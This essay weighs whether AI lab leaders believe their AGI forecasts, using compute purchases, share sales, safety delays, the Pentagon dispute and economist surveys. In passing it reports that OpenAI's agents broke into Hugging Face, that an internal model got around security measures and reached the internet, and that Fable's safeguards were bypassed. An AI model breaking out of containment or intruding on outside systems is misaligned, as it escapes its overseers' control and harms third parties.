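A lab has to order data centers a year or two before it needs them. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was then running at about $10 billion a year. At that pace it would reach $100 billion by late 2026 and $1 trillion by late 2027. If Amodei ordered $1 trillion a year of compute to match and revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, "no hedge on earth" could save the company. It would also bankrupt the company if the "country of geniuses" arrived in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027.

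Patel objected that real geniuses wouldn't have to wait for a bank or a drug company to hire them, because they could start their own companies or work on better AI. Amodei replied that new drugs still need trials and factories, and that each extra dollar spent on research compute yields less progress than the one before. He doubted that spending $1 trillion a year would be much more useful than spending $300 billion, but Patel said it would be if a competitor was spending the trillion.

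Patel also said that Amodei's purchases would suit someone who thought AI was ten years from producing trillions of dollars of value. Amodei denied thinking this and predicted that AI revenue would reach the trillions before 2030. He said the industry was tripling its capacity each year. At that rate it would have about 300 gigawatts in 2029, costing several trillion dollars a year, roughly what his forecast implies.

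Amodei's explanation of his caution makes sense, and he had given it before he spoke to Patel. Two months earlier, at the DealBook Summit, he said that Anthropic wanted to be safe "even in the 10th percentile scenario", a year so bad that he expected to do better nine times out of ten (Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*). But Patel's point about self-employed geniuses is good, and Amodei only partly answered it. By Amodei's own definition, powerful AI can do anything a remote worker can, and many remote workers earn money from work that doesn't require a drug trial. He may expect these systems to depend on human customers more than the word "geniuses" suggests, or he may be less sure of the date than he sounds. Either would make his forecast less dramatic without making him insincere.

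Amodei had also said he accepted the risk of having too little capacity, and Anthropic has since run short. In the third quarter, demand exceeded the capacity under its longer contracts, so it spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute, which costs more.

### How much a believer should buy

Shops that sell newspapers have the same problem as Amodei on a smaller scale, since they must order before they know how many people will come in. If the cost of each missing or unsold unit is fixed, the best order is the one for which

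probability that demand is no higher than the order = shortage cost ÷ (shortage cost + surplus cost)

In an example with invented numbers, a lab must order data centers for 2028. Each costs $10 billion a year to rent and brings in $30 billion if customers use it. The lab loses $20 billion in profit for each data center it needs but didn't order, and wastes $10 billion in rent on each one that sits empty. The formula gives 20 ÷ (20 + 10), or about 67 percent.

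A believer in near-term AGI thinks there is a 50 percent chance that customers will want 100 data centers, a 30 percent chance that they will want 40 and a 20 percent chance that they will want 20. A skeptic puts those chances at 5, 35 and 60 percent. The believer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that 40 will be enough, which is below the 67 percent threshold, so he orders 100. The skeptic thinks there is a 60 percent chance that 20 will be enough and a 95 percent chance that 40 will, so he orders 40. Anyone who saw the two orders could tell which one was the believer's.

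If empty data centers could bankrupt the lab, and that danger raised the cost of each one to $180 billion, the formula would give 20 ÷ 200, or 10 percent. Both men think there is more than a 10 percent chance that 20 data centers will be enough, so both would order 20, and their orders would no longer show who believes in AGI.

A company can absorb losses up to a point and then fails, so bankruptcy isn't really a steady cost per data center. Amodei's rule of surviving the tenth-percentile case accounts for this. In the example, that case is demand for 20 data centers, which would bring in $600 billion, enough to rent 60 if the lab had no other costs. The believer would therefore stop at 60, while the skeptic would still want only 40. The limit depends on how much the lab earns from each data center, which is why Amodei said his margins determined how much of a buffer he had.

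| How the lab treats the danger of overbuying | Believer orders | Skeptic orders |
|---|---|---|
| It loses only the rent | 100 | 40 |
| Each empty data center costs it $180 billion | 20 | 20 |
| It must survive demand for 20 | 60 | 40 |

So Anthropic's restraint and its large orders are both weak evidence about whether Amodei believes his own forecast. Patel was right that someone with a ten-year timeline might buy about the same amount.

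### OpenAI's cut and other people's money

OpenAI had made commitments worth $1.4 trillion by late 2025, according to Fortune (2025). A few months later it told investors it was aiming to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030, Futurism reported. The two totals cover different periods, so their annual averages are easier to compare. Altman had spread the $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year, while $600 billion over the five years to 2030 averages $120 billion a year, about a third less.

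Altman cut the budget without lengthening his timeline. Those two decisions don't match, but investors had become nervous, and even someone who believes his own forecast can only spend what other people will lend him. OpenAI's revenue projection from the same period is harder to reconcile with his forecasts. The company expected a little over $280 billion in 2030 (BingX's *OpenAI trims 2030 compute plan to $600B, down from $1.4T*). That would make it one of the world's largest companies, but it is less than 1% of what people earn from work, which Patel roughly estimates at $50 trillion a year. Altman has said that by 2030 AI will probably do things people can't. Either he expected such AI to earn surprisingly little for its maker, or OpenAI gave investors a number it was confident of beating, as companies often do.

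By November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together accounted for about 89 percent of the signed computing contracts that AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) tracks. The count leaves out data center leases.

| Signed computing contracts | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $671.5 billion | $730.4 billion |
| Not cancelable | $441.7 billion | None known |
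| Partly cancelable | $218 billion | $42.4 billion |
| Other or undisclosed | About $12 billion | $688 billion |

Anthropic can leave its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier seriously breaches them, so "not cancelable" is slightly too strong. Outsiders can't tell how firmly most of OpenAI's contracts bind the company, because it has not published an S-1. Anthropic looks more committed than OpenAI, but some of that difference may only reflect that Anthropic has disclosed more.

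If OpenAI fails, its suppliers and their lenders will lose a lot of money. According to Fortune, the *Financial Times* calculated in 2025 that companies supplying OpenAI had borrowed about $96 billion. Oracle's contract with OpenAI is worth around $300 billion. In November Oracle announced that the contract was fully funded and that any report to the contrary was "incorrect and wrong" (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). A chief executive who keeps much of the gain from a bet and passes on much of the loss has reason to bet heavily even if he thinks it will probably fail. OpenAI's orders are therefore weaker evidence of what Altman believes. The same applies to Anthropic, for which Forlini lists potential financing of up to $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. It applies less strongly there because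 Anthropic has more cash to lose.

### Shopping, advertising and research

OpenAI has also worked on products that have little to do with AGI. In September 2025 it began letting Americans buy goods inside ChatGPT and launched Sora, an app for making and sharing AI videos. In January 2026 it announced that it would test advertising, which Altman had called a "last resort" less than two years earlier. Some critics concluded that a company about to build AGI wouldn't bother with any of this.

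The criticism isn't fair, because even a lab that believes in AGI has a good reason to sell products. Amodei told Patel that a lab spending all its compute on training would have no revenue, and then nobody would finance its next data center. Advertising could fund the development of AGI, but it could also support a comfortable company that never builds it, so the choice of products doesn't show which of these the lab is pursuing. Altman's change of mind about advertising does suggest that OpenAI needed money more than he had expected.

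How a lab divides its compute between customers and research is more informative. According to Kahn, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026 on running its models for customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. It spent about four times as much on future models even while demand for its existing ones was strong. A company interested only in the next few quarters would probably have shifted more of its compute to customers.

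This split fits Amodei's forecast well, but competition could also produce it. Patel observed that a lab that stopped training new models would be profitable for about two months and then fall behind. Anthropic may therefore have to spend this way to stay competitive, whether or not it believes the forecast.

### What Nvidia buys and guarantees

Nvidia's bets are shorter-term than Anthropic's. The purchase commitments of almost $100 billion that Patel raised with Huang in April equaled less than two quarters of sales, at about $60 billion a quarter. Even the $250 billion that SemiAnalysis expected would equal about four quarters. Huang said that no shortage of parts lasts more than two or three years, because suppliers expand as soon as they see demand. His orders are consistent with a confident forecast of the next year or two, but they are very little evidence of whether he expects a country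 of geniuses after that.

Nvidia risks less than it appears to when it invests in its own customers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it puts $10 billion into a lab, which spends all of it on Nvidia chips that it couldn't otherwise have afforded. At a margin of 70 percent, the chips cost Nvidia $3 billion to supply. If the lab's shares then become worthless, Nvidia has lost $3 billion, not $10 billion. A chief executive could make that investment without thinking the lab would ever build AGI.

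Huang might also make such an investment so that Nvidia keeps many customers. Dylan Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, argues in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* that Huang is financing small cloud companies so that a few giants don't dominate the market.

Nvidia took a bigger risk in August 2026, when it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of obligations for a data center campus in Ohio that OpenAI will rent for as long as 20 years. If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia will cover certain lease and power payments and part of the value of the finished buildings. *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026) reports that Nvidia had considered guaranteeing about $250 billion, and that its shares fell about 4.5 percent during the day when that became public. Investors worried that Nvidia was funding demand for its own chips. Huang disputes this and says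 Nvidia is securing long-lived sites for its chips.

The guarantee is hard to reconcile with Huang's sales pitch. By the figures he gave Klein, a data center pays for itself in little more than a year, before running costs, so banks should be competing to finance one. Yet the developer in Ohio needed the guarantee to help it borrow. The lenders apparently doubted that OpenAI would pay the rent for 20 years, or that another tenant would pay as much. Huang may still believe his figures, since he was willing to risk Nvidia's money on the site. But he more than halved the guarantee he had considered, and Nvidia will be the only chip supplier for the first phase.

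The campus should have its first 800 megawatts in 2028 and needs new power plants to reach its planned 8 gigawatts. If the decisive year is 2027, most of the campus will come too late to be useful. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI doubts its own forecasts, because power plants take years to build and a company that believed those forecasts would face the same delays.

Nvidia also spends heavily on buying back its own shares, but buybacks are compatible with almost any opinion about AGI. In August 2025 its board approved another $60 billion of them, and in the first nine months of that financial year it returned $37 billion to shareholders through buybacks and dividends. Patel told Amodei that a company which takes profits is in effect admitting that others can do more with the money. By that reasoning, Huang doesn't expect AGI to reward whoever spends the most on it. But Nvidia had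 more cash than it could easily invest, because its suppliers could only expand so fast and regulators had blocked its largest attempted acquisition. A company may also buy its shares because it thinks they are cheap.

### How long the chips last

Companies spread the cost of a chip over the years they expect to use it. If a cloud company buys $30 billion of chips and writes them off over six years, it subtracts $5 billion a year from its profits. If it writes them off over three years, it subtracts $10 billion a year. A longer period makes AI look more profitable today, but if the chips don't stay useful that long, the company has to record a large loss later.

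In 2025 Microsoft and Google depreciated their servers over six years and Meta over five and a half. Amazon shortened the period for some of its servers from six years to five because AI was developing so fast. Amodei has suggested that some companies are too optimistic and "may be deluding themselves", according to TechDefused. He prefers to assume that faster and cheaper chips will arrive within a year and make the old ones less valuable.

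Huang has also argued that AI chips have a short useful life. In March 2025 he joked that once Nvidia's Blackwell chips were shipping in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away", referring to the previous generation. The remark helped Blackwell sales but hurt anyone who had borrowed money to buy Hoppers.

Microsoft has since provided a real example. It declined to renew a 2023 contract to rent computing capacity from Oracle, and by November 2026 it was turning that capacity off, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Winding Down Oracle Deal to Rent AI Cloud Capacity* (2026). The reported reason, according to 冷眸, was that Oracle's older Nvidia chips no longer met Microsoft's needs. So one large customer had finished with the chips after about three years. They may still have had value, since Oracle could rent them out for less demanding work.

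Write-off periods for chips can be used to test whether AI is as profitable as Huang tells his customers, but they are a poor test of AGI timelines, because Amodei's forecast of a "country of geniuses" could justify either a short period or a long one. The AI he predicts might soon design much better chips, so that today's quickly lose their value, or it might be so useful that even old chips are worth keeping to run it.

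### Share sales

Mark Stevens, a member of Nvidia's board, filed to sell up to $1 billion of his shares within days of Huang's announcement in September that AGI had arrived. People often treat an insider's sale as a sign of doubt about the company, but the analyst Gil Luria's reaction, which Roytburg quotes, was "Good for him." Huang sold six million shares in 2025, less than 1 percent of what he owned, for about $1 billion under a plan he had set up months before.

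An optimist has good reason to sell if most of his wealth is in one company. Suppose a lab employee thinks her shares are equally likely to triple or become worthless. On average she expects to make 50 percent by holding them. But if she keeps everything in the company, she has an even chance of losing it all. A standard rule for such bets, the Kelly criterion, gives the share of her wealth that will make it grow fastest in the long run:

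share to keep = chance of winning − (chance of losing ÷ profit per dollar if she wins)

Here that is 0.5 − (0.5 ÷ 2), or 25 percent, so she should sell three-quarters of her holding even though she thinks the company is a bargain. A colleague who puts the chance of tripling at two in three should keep half, and one who puts it at one in three should keep nothing. The fraction they sell is therefore some evidence of what they believe, but the sale alone is almost none. Newspapers usually report how much was sold but not how much the seller kept.

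Lab staff may also sell shares to give the money away, even if they believe in the company completely. Woo's *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* describes charities preparing for donations from AI researchers, many of them connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money.

Holding shares isn't much better as evidence. Existing shareholders sold only 23.6 million of the 980 million shares in Anthropic's November offering, about 2.4 percent, and the company sold the rest. This is weak evidence of confidence, because banks usually stop most insiders from selling for some months after a company goes public. Current and former OpenAI employees had more choice in October 2025, when the company had authorized sales of more than $10 billion of shares and they sold $6.6 billion. They kept about a third of what they could have sold,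 which is a mild sign that they expected the price to rise.

A belief in AGI can also give the same person reasons both to keep and to sell her shares. An engineer who expects AI to take her job should keep them, because they will provide income when her salary stops. If she also thinks AI may kill everyone within ten years, she has less reason to save and more reason to sell some of them and buy a house.

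## Acts that cost the company or the speaker

Selling shares or ordering chips can be profitable whether or not AGI is near. Giving up money, time or a job is better evidence of belief, because people who don't hold the belief have less reason to accept the loss. Some AI companies and employees have made such sacrifices, usually saying they did so because AI is dangerous.

A sacrifice for safety is mostly evidence that someone fears AI, which is different from believing that AGI is near. A lab chief who expected harmless AGI in two years would have every reason to hurry, while one who thought AGI was twenty years away might still hold back a model that helps criminals break into banks. The timing of a sacrifice can also be evidence about a timeline, since someone who expects trouble only in the 2040s doesn't need to make sacrifices for safety now.

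### The delayed training run

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large collection of data. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic will use the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical staff are also moving to safety work from the teams that make Anthropic's models more capable. Amodei said that no incident had prompted these changes.

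He called six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic took in about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter. If the new model would have raised that by a fifth (an invented figure), selling it six weeks later would cost about $1.6 billion, and shareholders would bear most of the loss. The cost may be lower because Anthropic's research continues, so the January run can start with better methods. The company has also been short of computing capacity, and chips that aren't training a new model can serve paying customers.

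Ortutay (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic's shares had begun trading only 11 days before the announcement. The announcement came too late to affect the price Anthropic got for them, but it could still have helped with recruitment and lobbying. Amodei proposes five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and describes Anthropic's voluntary steps as "a demonstration of our belief in these principles". By his own account, then, he meant people to notice the steps, and a wish for reputation is part of the explanation. Outsiders also have little way to check that Anthropic was ready to start training in November.

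The six-week delay will probably do little to postpone dangerous AI. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports a model estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favors pausing AI research as soon as possible. The median estimate is that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. But the test of sincerity is how much Anthropic loses by the delay, not how much the world gains. Amodei also said the delay was meant to make one model safer and harder to steal, and six weeks could help with that even if other dangerous models arrive on schedule.

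Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The forecasts below assume that labs keep to the wait the whole time AI is taking over AI research. The superintelligence figures come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which uses the AI Futures Project's model. The other figures come from Lifland.

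| Wait after each new model | AI research fully automated | Nearly all office work automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

The mathematician Olle Häggström first compared Amodei's plans to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers per hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he corrects the lower speed to 85.

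The 14-day wait is weaker evidence than it seems that Amodei believes AI is speeding up research. If a new model would make Anthropic's research 20 percent faster than the old one does, waiting 14 days loses about three days' work. But a lab chief who privately thought self-improvement was hype would expect to lose nothing by waiting, and could make the same promise. The staff moves are stronger evidence, because they include several of Anthropic's most senior capabilities leads. A company that thought powerful AI was fifteen years off could have hired safety researchers gradually and left those leads where they were.

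OpenAI has also paused work, but under more pressure. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models because an internal model had got around security measures and reached the internet. Almost any company would stop to fix a security failure like that, whatever it thought about AGI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing".

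Altman also said in September that OpenAI wouldn't sell shares to the public in 2026, because its safety and alignment work was unfinished (Huxiu's *从离开OpenAI，到拒绝五角大楼，Anthropic的四个侧面* (2026)). That could be expensive for a company that needs so much money. But the safety explanation could also be convenient for a company that was losing ground to Anthropic and didn't want investors to compare the two that autumn.

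### Models held back from customers

Amodei says Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make one generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Until then, only selected partners working on cyber defense could use them. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote in an October post quoted by Constantin (2026) in *I take responsibility*. By October, Anthropic was warning that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, so its lead over Chinese labs on that skill had lasted about eight months, and it had held back general release for about half of that time.

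The restriction also brought Anthropic some benefits. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from June, argues that "even the gating became a value proposition", since about two hundred vetted organizations in more than fifteen countries joined the program. Calling a model too dangerous to sell is also very good publicity for it. Anthropic was short of compute that spring, too, and might have struggled to serve Mythos to everyone. Still, a company that only wanted attention could have announced the danger in February and begun selling in March, instead of restricting the model for four months.

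The pause on new releases that Amodei announced in November is harder to interpret. Anthropic won't make new frontier models generally available until it improves its classifiers, the software that screens requests for dangerous uses, and some launches have already slipped. The company loses revenue by waiting, but it also has a strong business reason to wait. On June 9, it released Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for general use. Three days later, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Fable or Mythos because of a report that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it had to suspend both models worldwide within hours. Wanting to avoid another suspension might be reason enough to improve the classifiers, even for a chief executive who didn't fear AI.

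Holding back Mythos is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders thought it could do serious damage in the hands of hackers. It doesn't show that they expect a country of geniuses by 2027, because software that finds flaws in operating systems is dangerous even if progress stops there.

### The Pentagon dispute

Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused unless the government ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In late February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and wrote that the government would "not do business with them again" (Washington Examiner, *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*). The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for foreign adversaries.

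Anthropic lost a $200 million contract, equal to about 2 percent of the $9 billion a year it was taking in at the end of 2025. It told a court that the designation put billions of dollars of that year's revenue at risk. The dispute continued through the share sale. A district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, but a divided appeals court upheld a parallel designation in September. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection, and that its reputation could suffer significantly however the litigation ends.

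Consumers seem to have liked the refusal. By early March, Claude had reached second place in Apple's App Store and ChatGPT's uninstall rate had risen by 295 percent, according to Atlas Daily's *Dario Amodei Just Declared War on Sam Altman* (2026). Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February and $965 billion in late May, although rapid revenue growth explains most of the increase. A suspicious reader could conclude that the refusal was clever marketing.

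That theory doesn't account for Amodei having to decide before he knew how customers would react. Fighting with the president and the military would be a reckless way to promote a product, and some of Anthropic's own investors thought so. ifeng's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a translation of a profile in The Information, reports complaints that he wouldn't take advice on the Pentagon even from experienced technology executives. It also reports that one investor compared him to a religious leader.

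The refusal is therefore good evidence that Amodei will accept a loss for a principle, which makes it less likely that he says whatever is profitable. It is almost no evidence about his timeline, because someone could object to surveillance and autonomous weapons while expecting AI to stay as it is.

### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Amodei wrote his October post in reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. He listed nine decisions from the past year that he said had cost Anthropic commercially, including its support for SB 53, its refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, and biological safeguards so strict that biologists joke about them. Calvin had made his own list of nine, which included $500 billion of computing deals, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, a leaked draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law, and a letter to Congress,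 later withdrawn, that blamed Claude's break-ins on a misconfiguration.

Amodei called the spending ordinary business and accepted that Anthropic could have handled the bill and the letter better. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the sacrifices were real, but that other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them, in ways the public can't easily see.

Calvin's most serious complaint was about the Responsible Scaling Policy. In the first version, published in September 2023, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. The same document let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers didn't match them. A second version in October 2024 replaced some numerical limits with vaguer ones, and SaferAI, a group that grades labs on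 risk management, lowered Anthropic's score. On February 24, 2026, version 3.0 replaced the commitment to pause unilaterally with regular risk reports, recommendations for the whole industry and nonbinding public goals. According to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, which cites Axios, Anthropic will still hold back dangerous AI, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

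Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that promises to act alone no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". If Anthropic stopped, developers with weaker protections would take the lead. GovAI, a research institute, largely agreed and pointed out that Anthropic hadn't weakened any existing safeguard. It also warned that companies that had copied the policy might now follow Anthropic in retreating from it.

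Critics mostly accept Kaplan's logic but object to what it reveals. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* stresses that nobody forced the most safety-minded company in the industry to remove its founding promise. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* observes that Anthropic's valuation was higher each time it weakened its commitments, and that it raised $30 billion in the same month as the last change. Investors had paid for growth, which a long pause would interrupt. In June, Anthropic suggested an international mechanism for slowing AI down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, that he didn't think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted to go "full speed ahead".

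The revision is evidence against the idea that Anthropic will always put safety first, but it fits a belief in short timelines rather well. A promise to pause when models become too dangerous has little effect on a company if that day is decades away, so a company that secretly expected slow progress could have left the promise in place and enjoyed the praise. Anthropic accepted bad publicity to get out of the promise, presumably because it expected to have to pause.

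Anthropic took a similar position in its S-1. Mowshowitz summarizes it as a willingness to accept outside evaluators on its own, but to do the rest of "pacing the frontier" only once the whole industry joins in. Five weeks later, Anthropic unilaterally delayed its training run. That was somewhat more than it had led investors to expect, but it could absorb the delay, since six weeks is half of a three-month lead. Amodei argues that Anthropic has to stay at the frontier to influence other labs, and every sacrifice he lists left it there. Nobody outside the company can know whether he would give up the lead until he faces that choice.

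### People who gave up jobs and shares

Daniel Kokotajlo made the clearest individual sacrifice. When he left OpenAI in 2024, the company told him he would lose his shares unless he signed an agreement not to criticize it. He refused. The *New York Times* reported that the shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. OpenAI dropped the threat after a public outcry and he kept the shares, but he expected to lose them when he refused. He put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 50 percent and the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70 percent. He is now a well-known forecaster and leads the AI Futures Project, but few people would give up $1.7 million for a small chance of such a career. He left because he didn't trust OpenAI to handle AGI responsibly, so his refusal is evidence that he believed both that AGI was near and that it was dangerous.

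The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly. He left about two months before the share sale and gave up at least his salary and any shares he had yet to earn. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left his company by early October and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026). His complaint is about how OpenAI works, so it is weaker evidence of when he expects AGI.

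These departures make it harder to believe that employees privately regard the alarm as a sales pitch. They don't show what Altman or Amodei believes, since both Kokotajlo and Coxon accused their employers of not taking the danger seriously enough. They also don't show what most staff think. Calm employees have no reason to resign in public, so the public resignations would come from alarmed employees even if most staff were calm.

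Evan Hubinger, who put the risk of extinction above 10 percent within a decade, stayed at Anthropic. His bluntness weeks before a share sale might have annoyed the company's lawyers, but he was hardly defying his employer, since Amodei had given similar odds. The same remark from a senior Nvidia engineer would be much stronger evidence that the speaker believed it.

Amodei wrote in January that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. The pledge weakens the theory that they exaggerate to get rich, though a founder with $10 billion would still have $2 billion left. They also still have a reason to want a high share price, since the charities would get more. Nor does the pledge show that they expect AGI soon, because someone who expected AI to remain a normal technology could make the same one.

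The costly act most relevant to Amodei's timeline happened before Anthropic existed. According to ifeng, his safety team at OpenAI worried that GPT-3 might reach AGI before the company had even started training it, and their concern delayed a $1 billion investment from Microsoft for months. GPT-3, released in 2020, was nowhere near AGI, so the worry was badly mistaken. But it was almost certainly sincere, because the team had no product of its own to promote, the dispute wasn't public, and OpenAI badly needed the money. The story comes from a profile based largely on unnamed sources. If the story is accurate, Amodei took very short timelines seriously at least seven years ago, when doing so made it harder to raise money.

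### What a costly act by Nvidia would look like

Selling as many chips as he can makes sense for Huang whether he sincerely thinks engineers can keep AI safe or is secretly afraid of AI but cares more about profit. He is in much the same position as a homeowner who thinks the river won't flood and so doesn't buy flood insurance, which also saves money. Narayanan and Kapoor do recommend spending on resilience, but their view of AI as a normal technology is mostly a reason to carry on as before.

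Nvidia's lack of sacrifices for safety is therefore not evidence that Huang is insincere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability that he would turn down a large order on safety grounds is 0.02, whether or not he is sincere. The probability that he doesn't is then 0.98 either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and his carrying on as usual is not evidence about his sincerity. For a lab chief who says AI may kill people, making no such sacrifices would be mild evidence of insincerity. Amodei's claim is easier to test because it commits him to doing things he would otherwise avoid, but this doesn't make it more likely to be true.

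Selling insurance against a catastrophic AI accident would test whether Huang is as calm about AI as he sounds, because he would expect Nvidia to profit from it only if he thought the risk was low. Suppose Nvidia offered $50 billion of cover for $1 billion a year. If Huang thought the annual risk was 0.1 percent, he would expect Nvidia to make about $950 million a year. If he privately thought it was 5 percent, he would expect it to lose $1.5 billion a year. The policy couldn't test his view of extinction, since nobody would be left to make a claim. Nvidia might also decline to sell it for ordinary business reasons, whatever Huang believes.

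Nvidia's guarantee of up to $105 billion for OpenAI's campus in Ohio is the closest it has come to an act that costs the company. Huang agreed to it in August, a month after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. If an AI disaster led a court or a government to ruin OpenAI, Nvidia would have to pay. A chief executive who privately expected such a disaster would have been reluctant to sign, so the guarantee is some evidence that Huang's calm is real. The evidence is limited because Nvidia also sells many chips through the deal.

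Huang could also act on his rule that labs should shut down if they can't control their products. If a lab admitted it had lost control, he could refuse to supply it, which would cost Nvidia a major customer. He hasn't had to do this, because no lab has made quite that admission.

Dina reported that Huang didn't echo Trump's description of AI fears as a "hoax" during their on-stage phone call. Nvidia needs Trump's goodwill for its export licenses, and agreeing would have been easy, so Huang probably would have agreed if he simply said whatever was useful. But calling the fears a hoax would have accused his largest customers of fraud, and he gave Trump most of what he wanted by calling the predictions unscientific. He risked little by not agreeing, so this is only weak evidence that he says what he believes, though it does suggest that he distinguishes between thinking the labs are wrong and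 thinking they are lying.

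## Surveys and financial markets as a comparison

Few people can show what they believe by refusing $1.7 million, as Kokotajlo did, but many have answered surveys about AI, and many more own bonds or shares whose value depends on future economic growth. Most of them gain nothing by saying that AGI is near or that it is safe, so their forecasts can serve as a baseline for those of Amodei, Altman and Huang. Survey answers from AI company employees are especially interesting because these employees know the technology and have no audience to persuade, although their shares still give them a stake in its success.

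Comparing a claim with surveys and financial markets can show that it is unusual, but not whether the speaker believes it. An executive may make an unusual forecast because he has seen an unreleased model or because he wants to raise money. He could also repeat a common forecast without believing it.

### What AI company employees expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) and the general public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took about eight hours to complete. In every group, including the AI company employees, the median respondent expected the US economy to grow by about 2.5 percent a year until 2030, compared with about 2.4 percent a year over the previous five years. These forecasts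 were slightly higher than most official and commercial ones, which were close to 2 percent, but far below the growth of 5 or 10 percent or more that Altman and Amodei talk about, according to Roytburg.

For most questions, Karger and colleagues combine the employees with the policy researchers. The table gives each group's median forecast of annual growth, both overall and if AI advances rapidly by 2030.

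| Group | People | Growth, 2025–29 | Growth, 2045–49 | 2025–29, if AI advances rapidly | 2045–49, if AI advances rapidly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI company employees and policy researchers | 27 and 25 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 401 | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Respondents also gave probabilities for three scenarios of AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of the freelance programming jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, writes prize-worthy books and does years of research in months or days. The ranges below cover the middle half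 of each group's answers.

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 17–60% | 32–65% | 7–20% |
| AI company employees and policy researchers | 17–60% | 30–60% | 5–20% |
| Superforecasters | 30–66% | 30–55% | 5–15% |
| General public | 20–60% | 30–55% | 5–25% |

The people who work on AI gave almost the same answers as the economists. About three-quarters of them put the chance of rapid progress at 20 percent or less, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's "very strong chance" of powerful AI within a few years. But the rapid scenario also requires robots that can help in any home or factory, whereas powerful AI could do all its work through a computer. Respondents whose written explanations departed from the scenarios mostly expected AI's thinking to improve faster than its ability to move things around. Someone who expected a country of geniuses by 2027 could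 therefore have put most of the probability on moderate progress.

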